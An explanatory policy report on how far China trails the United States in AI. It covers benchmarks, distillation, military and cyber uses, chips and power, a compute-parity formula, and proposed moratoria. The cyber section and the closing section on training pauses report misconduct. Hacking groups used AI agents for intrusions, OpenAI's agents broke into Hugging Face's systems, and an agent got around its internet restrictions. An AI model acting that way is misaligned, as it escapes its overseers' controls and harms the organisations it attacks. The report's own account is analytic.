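*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, the private results can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a model scores lower if its host runs it badly.

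Small differences in reliability matter more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 13 percent. Buyers who want software to work unsupervised for hours may therefore notice a gap that barely shows up on tests of single questions.

Release dates can also hide part of the lead. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its model immediately, a six-month gap between the releases means an actual lag of nine months.

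The Chinese companies also serve fewer customers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Despite these doubts, Chinese models may still be useful for more than passing tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic rich. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adjust its setup to get the best out of them.

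### Copying American models' outputs

A developer can catch up partly by distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't have to work out for itself what a good answer looks like, so it saves compute and the cost of hiring experts to write examples.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion tokens. That is far less than the trillions of tokens from which a model first learns language and facts, but it is a lot for the later stage of training, when the model learns to follow instructions, write software and use tools.

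That later stage now matters more. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the stage's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by late 2026. The stage's importance is also a reason to doubt that China's surveillance records give the country an advantage in data, because such raw data is hard to turn into training examples and Chinese developers still buy specialised ones.

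In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin thinks copying explains little of China's progress in AI. He notes that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that American developers distil one another's models too. The American company Cursor built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent access. Graylin's figures show that Chinese developers can do original work, but not how much of their progress came from copying.

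Compute estimates don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although its GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2.5 scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0 and came out almost six months later. Distillation could explain part of the difference in compute. So could better methods, many of which developers learn from published papers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for that model's results is that its developer, Z.ai, is very good at its work.

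The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so uneven. The public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, so they provide fewer answers to such requests for a developer to copy. Chinese developers also cannot distil a model that an American company has not released.

### Military use

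Many military uses of AI do not need a frontier model. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small model on its own chip, often without a radio link, and depends more on good sensors, suitable training images and cheap manufacturing. The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but reportedly fell well short. China is the world's largest manufacturer of small drones, an advantage that a lag in language models does not affect.

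Frontier models are more useful for summarising intelligence, comparing plans and finding flaws in software. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for such work. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen Chinese army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Tenders and exhibitions indicate what the army wants, but they are poor evidence that the systems work. A university with close army ties has bought American H200 chips, which suggests that Chinese military researchers still want better hardware than they can buy at home.

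The American and Chinese militaries can use only the models they have approved and installed. Graylin writes that approving a model for American networks that carry secret data can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that the United States used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan its recent operations in Iran. If China's military had deployed a new Chinese model eight months behind the frontier, it would have been using technology a year ahead of the Americans'.

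Graylin says Chinese agencies have far fewer testing delays, but he gives no figures, and outsiders know little about how quickly China's army adopts software. Still, cutting the 12-month approval time in his example to four months would give American forces models eight months newer, a gain as large as the whole measured lead over China, without any new data centres.

### Cyber operations

Chinese state hackers were a serious threat before they had good AI. In February 2024, American agencies said a group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years.

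The best-known hacking case involving AI used an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though it sometimes invented results. China's lag in models did not protect those targets. But because the hackers used Anthropic's servers, the company could detect them and close their accounts, which it could not have done if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

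Two abilities would make such a model much more dangerous: carrying out a whole attack on a network, and turning a software flaw into control of someone else's computer. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had partly reached the first. It completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

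GLM-5.3 came closer to the second. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but many groups could afford to do it at that price.

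The American lead gives companies with access to the best closed models several months to search their software for flaws before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities. A six-month lead is useful to a browser maker but does little for a hospital that takes a year to replace old equipment.

Once a model's parameters are public, safeguards do little to lengthen this period because users can remove them. Even with its safeguards intact, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI used to test them. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai did delay publishing the next version to work on cyber risks. The US government's voluntary cyber-risk reviews reportedly exclude open-weight models.

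Open models help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief, Clem Delangue, thinks tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, much faster than a hospital can.

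Delays in sharing American test results have sometimes used up part of the warning time. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

### Wide use and exports

A country might gain more from using good AI throughout its economy than from inventing the best model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument from history. In his account, the United States overtook Britain by training enough engineers to spread new machinery across many industries, although Britain and Germany led in many of the inventions.

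Graylin believes China is following this course. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot had passed 100 million daily users by the first half of 2026, and China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. Robots are weak evidence of AI use, since many repeat fixed movements in factories that China would have anyway. Ding himself has argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. Chinese AI companies' low revenue fits that view, although a price war also keeps revenue down.

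The export figures are stronger. Graylin counted more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 other models built from them. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, which lets developers switch between models, were Chinese. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. These numbers exaggerate China's share of all use, because one person or an automated program can download a model many times and OpenRouter attracts developers who look for low prices.

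Price is the main attraction of Chinese models. A long run on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheapest model also made the least progress. The price advantage shrinks against small American models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the test. Li reports that Chinese officials and companies hope cheap electricity in places such as Ulanqab will further lower the cost of running models and help them sell abroad.

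China's gains from exporting open-weight models are less clear. A foreign company that runs Qwen on its own computers pays Alibaba nothing. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Beijing also gets little leverage over users, because nobody can withdraw a model users have already downloaded.

Influence over standards and opinions may be worth more. Developers who build on Chinese models may later prefer Chinese chips and cloud services that work well with them. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as American models. The threat to American companies is more immediate, because a free model six months behind the frontier limits what they can charge for all but their best models. They need high revenue to pay for their data centres, so Chinese exports could slow American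 construction even if China never takes the lead.

### China's stated aims

China's government has published targets for AI since 2017, when the State Council's development plan called for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, with uses in science, industry, public services and government. Neither plan sets a goal of being first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

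China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, from July 2025, calls for international cooperation. The United States released its own AI Action Plan the same month, and Graylin observes that neither plan mentions the other country.

Such documents are uncertain evidence of what China will do. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, warns that Americans often mistake the ambitions in them for achievements. The documents could also understate what China is doing, since a government would not announce a secret military project.

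Beijing's limits on American chips help Chinese chipmakers but worsen China's current chip shortage. A government that expected the AI race to be decided in the next year or two would be unlikely to accept that. This suggests that Chinese leaders care more about self-reliance over a decade than about the next frontier model, though they could change their minds quickly if a model alarmed them.

### Whether the first to arrive wins

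Some American officials and AI developers believe that the first country to build very advanced AI will gain a lasting and decisive advantage. If so, even a short lead would justify almost any sacrifice. David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. The belief depends on three assumptions: that reaching some level of AI capability decides the race, that others will be slow to imitate the winner, and that the winner can turn better AI into power before they do.

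Graylin argues that the AI race has no finish line, because AI improves continuously and no single level of ability would make a country all-powerful. The best reply doesn't depend on a finish line. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI, predicts that AI systems will take over AI research, possibly in 2027 or 2028. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, makes progress 25 times as fast rather than a thousand, because the researchers still have to wait for compute to test their ideas.

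At 25 times the old rate, three months would bring about six years' worth of progress. A lead that is barely visible today could briefly become enormous, although the follower would also speed up on reaching the same stage. The figure of 25 comes from a model of systems that do not exist yet, so it shows how a short lead could become decisive but not that this is likely. The group also says that if the acceleration came only in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position, because by then it might make plenty of its own chips.

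The record so far is against the assumption that China will be slow to imitate American advances. Chinese developers have matched each one within about a year or less, even as American export controls grew stricter. Graylin puts the lag at two or three months, well below the government measurements, but his argument would hold almost as well if the lag were eight months. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of capable developers, so stopping one of them would achieve little.

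However, imitation could become harder when it matters most. If an American company used its best model only for its own research, competitors would have no answers to distil and would have to steal the model or reinvent it. AI Futures Project expects China to attempt theft and to concentrate its computing power in one national project with about 10 percent of the world's AI compute. It expects the leading American project to have 15 to 20 percent. A copied model is also less useful to a country with too few chips to run many copies of it, especially if the copies are supposed to do research.

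Graylin argues that a brief lead in AI would be decisive only if the United States used untested AI for an all-out first strike. China would retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons, and better software would not reliably prevent that. Without such a strike, China may catch up while the US military tests a new system, trains people and changes its plans. Graylin compares AI with the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country that had the bomb for four years, but it did not gain lasting control of world affairs.

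The comparison may understate how fast AI could spread, because software can be copied in minutes without the factories that bombs require. A country could also use a lead without attacking anyone, by securing its own networks, designing better weapons or developing products that others need. Those are good reasons to want a lead, but a rival a few months behind could soon do much the same. The weakest of the three assumptions is that a lead can quickly be turned into an advantage, because the American military has taken more than a year to approve some chatbots. Even so, Graylin accepts that export controls could provide time to prepare if a conflict broke out.

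He proposes cooperation instead, and compares the situation to the stag hunt, a puzzle from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is chasing alone while China catches hares by putting ordinary AI to use.

The stag hunt describes AI safety better than AI invention. In the puzzle, neither hunter can catch the stag alone, but the United States might well build superintelligence without China's help. Neither country can protect itself alone from dangerous models that the other develops or publishes, and each would gain from a safety agreement only if the other kept it.

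## How analysts weigh American limits against Chinese capabilities

Analysts mostly agree that China has more spare electricity and the United States has far more chips, but they disagree about which shortage will end first. Some doubt that the two countries are in a race at all. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners, one layer of technology at a time. It puts China ahead in energy and far ahead in raw materials and connected devices. It finds that the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud computing, and that the two sides are level in AI models. Which side leads overall depends on which layer matters most, and by when.

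### Electricity and permission

In 2025, Anthropic warned that infrastructure shortages might start to limit American AI significantly by 2028. It expected a gigawatt site to take up to two years to build and most approvals to come before construction, so a site due to open in 2028 would need its approvals by 2026. Many American approvals take years, while Chinese regulators typically issue construction permits in three to six months.

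The fastest American developers have beaten that schedule. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 MW of power after 13 months. Amazon's Indiana campus had nearly 500 MW within 18 months, as construction and air permitting went ahead at the same time. But both projects had friendly state governments and started before most of the public turned against data centres.

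Anthropic and OpenAI, which warned of an "electron gap", both need a great deal of power, so they gain if the government treats the power supply as a matter of national security. That is a reason to check their figures, but PJM's two failed auctions are independent evidence that part of the problem is real.

Jensen Huang's evidence suggests the opposite. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* quotes Nvidia's chief executive on the Chinese: "They have datacenters that are sitting completely empty, fully powered." Datacenters that have power but sit empty are short of chips or customers. Huang also has an interest in the argument that China will win anyway, because it makes restrictions on Nvidia's sales there look pointless.

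China's state media also prefer to focus on electricity. In *The Race to Power AI* (2026), published by the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Andrey Pochelyntsev argues that the best chips are useless without a reliable electricity supply. He credits a national plan that moves model training and data storage to western China, where building and running a data centre costs 50 to 70 percent as much as in the east. He also concedes that coal supplies about 70 percent of the electricity Chinese data centres use. His main point is true, but China already has the electricity and lacks the best chips.

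Brad Carson, a former congressman and Pentagon official, now works on AI regulation rather than in the energy or chip industry. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, he says he has bet a friend that the United States will not find the energy it needs unless data centres or chips become much more efficient. He calculates that meeting 80 GW of continuous demand would take about 75 reactors the size of Three Mile Island's, and he doubts that the country can build the equivalent in five or six years.

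Developers have since ordered about 75 GW of on-site generators, so the equipment may be less of an obstacle than he thought. But only 2 or 3 GW of that is running, so he could still win his bet.

In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, the investor Shayne Heffernan makes the boldest version of the claim, writing that energy will settle the contest because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 49 GW short of power by 2028.

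But he estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. SMIC manufactures Huawei's chips, and he cites an estimate that only 26 percent of its advanced chips work, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's. On those figures, energy would decide the contest only if American growth stalled long enough for China to fix its chip factories.

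### Chips

AI Futures Project, by contrast, estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. It thinks export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were reportedly spending a quarter as much on chips as American companies.

The group sees enforcement of the controls as the main uncertainty. It expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement stays weak, but a strong lead to last until 2035 or later if enforcement becomes strict and covers chipmaking equipment. It notes that the agency responsible had a budget of only $200 million, and that one think tank's plan for better enforcement would cost $57 million. A gigawatt of data centre capacity costs several hundred times as much.

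This view has support inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years* reports that executives at a Shanghai investment forum in March 2026 put China that far behind in data-centre chips. At such a forum, a shortage can be a reason to ask for money. TrendForce's *NVIDIA–Huawei AI Chip Gap Could Reach 17× by 2H27* summarises the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, which projects that the performance gap between the two companies' chips will grow.

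If the executives are right, the American advantage in chips will last until between 2031 and 2036. AI Futures Project concedes that later breakthroughs would favour China, so its disagreement with people who stress electricity is partly about when the breakthroughs will come. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2028 should worry mostly about chips, but there is more reason to worry about power stations if the expected date is 2036.

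CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national chip totals are the wrong measure. It puts the American total at 14.3 million AI accelerators and China's at 4.6 million, but argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the best American models. It says China has enough to match leading American training runs, which use about 100,000 processors. The paper compares this with nuclear deterrence, which does not require equal arsenals.

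That threshold has risen quickly, and Colossus 2 alone now has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. China could probably match one large American training run by concentrating its chips, but it would find it harder to also match all the experiments that several American companies carry out. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) similarly concluded that China would probably remain "at least a close second".

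### Building with allies

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that America is short of power and public support, and propose putting more data centres in allied democracies. Their financial model ranks ten countries by the lifetime value of a 100 MW data centre. The United States comes second, behind the United Arab Emirates. It would fall to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well, if American projects took a year longer, and rise to first if they took nine months less.

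The paper's aim is for democracies to keep their share, not for the whole world to build faster. It proposes spreading the sites over more countries so that no one population has to accept them all. It adds that China generates far more electricity than the United States, but less than the United States, its main allies and India combined.

That total is of limited use because a data centre in Ohio cannot use electricity generated in India. Some of the allies also take longer than the United States to get from approval to first operation. The table gives the paper's estimates of these times, excluding any effect of the war in Iran.

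| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The United Arab Emirates, the fastest country on the list, is an autocracy in a war zone. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres there and damaged another in Bahrain. In the paper's model, the country would fall to sixth place if a long war delayed its projects by a year.

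Export controls also complicate the plan. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that analysts expect Washington's November rules to slow investment in Malaysia and its neighbours, which had been building partly for Chinese customers. The rules help keep compute from China, but they also make it less attractive to build in countries a coalition might want as members.

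Sites in Canada, Finland and perhaps India could still make up for some American delays if American companies own or rent them and the host governments remain friendly.

### Whether there is a race

Carson asks what winning the AI race with China would mean. He points out that historians usually describe arms races as expensive and futile, yet in Washington this one has become the strongest argument against regulating AI at home. Graylin notes that AI companies and their investors, who want light regulation and public money, make this argument most loudly.

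Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* considers what would happen if AI were about as important as electricity or the car. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power, and every developed country now has electricity. *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay, describes a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either finishes, because neither can control what it has built.

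The two essays reject the race for incompatible reasons. If AI is an ordinary technology, coming second does little harm, so the United States can build at whatever pace its voters accept, and an agreement with Beijing is optional. If AI is as dangerous as *The Hopium Wars* claims, an American slowdown isn't enough by itself, and an agreement is essential because China could still build the technology.

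### Earning consent or overriding it

Some of those who accept the premise of a race with China want to limit local vetoes. Anthropic wrote that the United States should not copy China's approach to permits, but it proposed putting data centres on federal land to avoid state and local zoning, and requiring some grid connections for national security. These measures would save time, but they would take the decision away from people who live nearby.

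Carson doubts that building more power plants and a better grid for AI can work politically. He says it was hard to persuade people to live near new power plants even when the plants were meant to light their homes. Now companies want the public to accept plants, and perhaps pay a trillion dollars for a better grid, for a technology that the companies say will take people's jobs.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that governments offer quick decisions in exchange for public benefits, such as clean power or payment for grid upgrades. They estimate that delay costs $5.5 billion per gigawatt-year, which suggests how much room there is to bargain. If a developer opened a one-gigawatt site a year sooner and gave a tenth of the savings to a county of 50,000 people, each resident would get $11,000. Money will not win over every opponent, but few developers have offered anything close to that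 amount.

Opponents of a national ban also appeal to consent. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) argues that towns can already refuse data centres, so a federal ban would mainly take the choice away from towns that want them. Anyone who makes that argument should also object when Washington overrides a town's refusal.

### A formula for catching up

Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, accepts that America is far ahead but argues that in a technology race, existing capacity matters less than how fast a country adds more.

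Suppose the United States has *R* times as much installed compute as China. Each year, American compute is multiplied by a growth factor *g*<sub>US</sub> and Chinese compute by *g*<sub>China</sub>. After *t* years the ratio between them is:

*R × (g<sub>US</sub> ÷ g<sub>China</sub>)<sup>t</sup>.*

The countries are level when this equals one. Taking natural logarithms (ln) and solving for *t* gives:

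*Years to parity = ln R ÷ (ln g<sub>China</sub> − ln g<sub>US</sub>).*

This works only if China grows faster. Otherwise, it never catches up, however small *R* is.

Two examples with invented numbers illustrate the formula. If America has five times China's compute, and China's triples each year while America's doubles, China catches up in about 4 years. If China's doubles each year while America's grows by 50%, it takes about 5.6 years.

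If America adds nothing for a year while China doubles, the ratio falls from 5 to 2.5. If America then resumes growing 1.5-fold a year and China keeps doubling, they reach parity 3.2 years after the halt ends, or 4.2 years from its start. That is 1.4 years sooner than without the halt, because America loses a year of 1.5-fold growth and China normally needs 1.4 years to close a gap of that size.

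### Real values for the formula

Estimates of the current ratio vary. AI Futures Project's shares give a ratio of 5, and the Carnegie paper's shares of 75 and 14 percent give 5.4. Lacalle cites a count by location of 72 percent against about 10 percent, which gives 7.2. The calculations below use 7.2.

Lacalle reports that the United States received 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI, newly sold capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the world's total compute grows at that rate and the United States keeps receiving 78 percent of new compute, American compute will grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

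Chinese growth is harder to estimate:

- China's industry ministry, cited by Lacalle, says the country's AI computing capacity rose 146 percent in a year, a factor of 2.46. Official capacity may include idle centres and weak processors.
- Estimates of chip supply from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk imply less. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory. Chinese factories should add about 1.1 million in 2026 and smugglers, at last year's rate, 0.3 million. That is a factor of about 1.8, or 2.1 if the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are let in.

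Lacalle also expects China's data-centre capacity to grow from 32 to 40 GW in 2026, an increase of only 25 percent. Even if computing per watt rose by 40 percent that year, China's total compute would grow by a factor of 1.75, close to the lower estimate.

The table gives the years to parity from a ratio of 7.2.

| American growth factor | If China grows by 1.8 a year | If China grows by 2.46 a year |
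|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (current estimate) | Never | Never |
| 2.0 | Never | 9.5 years |
| 1.5 | 10.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 1.25 | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |

The American lead in compute is growing at current rates, so by Lacalle's figures China would never catch up. He is right that the rate of growth matters most. Starting from a ratio of 5 shortens each catch-up time in the table by less than a fifth, while slower American growth can change "never" to four years.

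No country can keep multiplying its compute by 2.6 every year for a decade, so the long periods in the table are not forecasts. The formula is more useful for the next two or three years. It counts compute by location, so it leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it does not measure the lead in models.

### A national moratorium

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is the proposal most likely to slow American growth abruptly. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. Heffernan, who attacks the bill in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, writes that it would ban building or upgrading AI data centres. A site counts as an AI data centre if it exceeds 20 MW and has dense server racks or liquid cooling, or if a company uses it to develop or run AI models at scale.

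The ban would last until Congress passed laws on many subjects. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists government review of AI products before release, measures against job losses, union protections, and guarantees that data centres will not raise electricity costs. Communities would also have to approve each site. Congress could take years to agree on them all, so the ban has no predictable end date.

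Critics of the proposed moratorium on AI data centres say it would help China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the bill could be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". WSOC-TV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to a "surrender flag", and that the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed.

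Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez reply that their bill will stop a race between countries to be the first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders and AOC want to try and pause US data center*. But an American law cannot stop Chinese companies from building. The bill's only tool against them is a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

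If American compute stopped growing for a year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 7.2 to 4.0 if China's compute grew by a factor of 1.8, or to 2.9 if it grew by a factor of 2.46. At those rates, China would draw level after 2.2 to 3.4 years of a total American halt. If the export ban also ended smuggling and legal sales, China could add only its own chips, and the ratio after one year would be about 4.4.

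The claim that a moratorium would "hand China the lead" is therefore wrong for a one-year halt but could be right for a three-year halt. The calculation also understates a moratorium's effect. Builders would lay off electricians and give up their places in the queue for turbines, so growth would not return to its old rate as soon as the moratorium ended.

In another respect the calculation is too harsh, because American companies could still put chips in data centres abroad if the host country had comparable laws. They might also be able to replace old chips at home with better ones, depending on what regulators counted as an upgrade.

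The bill is unlikely to become law while Trump is president. Its House co-sponsors increased from nine in June to 20 by November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

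### Narrower policies after the midterms

State governments can act sooner. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) ties China's progress to what American governments do next. It cites Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas, which added uncertainty to projects already waiting for grid connections and environmental reviews.

A pause would matter most in Texas. Heffernan cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the state accounts for nearly 30 percent of the American capacity due in 2028. The table compares three illustrative cases, which are separate from DIGITIMES's scenarios and all start from a ratio of 7.2. In the second case, state pauses remove 30 percent of one year's additions, and developers replace none of that capacity elsewhere.

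| Case | American growth factor | Ratio after a year, China at 1.8 | Ratio after a year, China at 2.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new limits | 2.6 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| State pauses | 2.12 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| National halt | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The American lead would keep growing even during a complete Texas pause if China's chip supply is as small as Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimate. If the Chinese government's figure is right, the lead would shrink by about a seventh in a year. A pause of several years in several large states would be much more serious.

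Chip policy could change how much more computing power America adds than China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Institute for Progress projections for the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much with large legal exports of Nvidia's better chips.

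If China's additions were half of America's for a year, the ratio would fall from 7.2 to about 2.8, even if America cancelled no data centres. That fall is as large as the one a one-year national halt would cause, even with China growing at the official rate. China would probably not buy that many chips, because Beijing currently limits imports, but the comparison is a problem for anyone who opposes a moratorium because of China and also supports selling it chips.

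Congress seems more likely to agree on chip export controls than on a moratorium. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push, after the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed, to put stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also expects Democrats to seek new rules on data centres, but considers the scope and timing of any laws uncertain under a divided government.

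Stricter controls would also have gaps. The Straits Times found drafting errors in the November rules and noted that Chinese companies could still lease data centres in the United States.

### What safety rules cost

Opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules would make America lose its lead. Alexander tried to estimate how much of that lead would be lost under laws such as California's SB 53, which make the largest developers publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers.

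He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a large company would pay $25 million for similar work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a future model. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

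A 2 percent cost would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. If the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute advantage, as his estimate suggests, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that the direct cost of compliance is the smallest part of the burden of regulation. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but it slows the work of the other 97.5 percent. Regulation also tends to grow, as it did in finance after 2008. Alexander answered that his 1 percent estimate already included complexity and delay.

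Neither side has measured the delay. If the true cost were 20 percent of training compute, ten times Alexander's figure, the same calculation would give a delay of five to ten weeks. A rule that held back every new model for a month would cause a delay of up to a month, however much it cost in dollars. The delay therefore depends mainly on whether companies have to wait for permission. SB 53 does not require them to wait, but the moratorium's sponsors want such a requirement.

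Some of Alexander's readers raised the better objection that activists also ask for limits on training compute. Such a cap holds the companies back more each year, because their supply of chips keeps growing while the largest permitted model stays the same size.

Other safety rules could widen the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and requiring chips to report their location would make them harder to smuggle. Strange Loop Canon doubts that the SB 53 rule would change much, since companies already guard models worth billions of dollars.

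Alexander thinks rules on the use of AI deserve more concern than tests at three or four rich companies. A 2024 Colorado law, for example, requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that let AI make decisions. China hopes to gain by using AI more widely, so rules that discourage thousands of ordinary users could do America more harm. Graylin also stresses wide use, but he thinks sensible rules would speed AI's spread by reducing the public's fear of it. He notes that China regulates its own AI industry heavily.

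### Spending a lead on safety

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a safety reason for wanting a lead, unrelated to defeating China. The closer the race, the more pressure developers feel to skip safety work. A country six months ahead could spend three months testing its best model and still be ahead when it finished.

In 2026 American companies began to pause some of their AI training, mostly after their own systems had caused trouble. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned run. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

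These pauses did not reduce America's compute, because construction continued and chips that were not training one model could do other work. They can delay model development. Two weeks is between 6 and 12 percent of a lead of four to eight months, but the national lead would shrink by that much only if the paused company was in front and no American competitor overtook it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause work on every AI system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a tenth of what it takes to train a recent frontier model. Heffernan reports that the pause would last until a new federal department was staffed and had issued safety rules.

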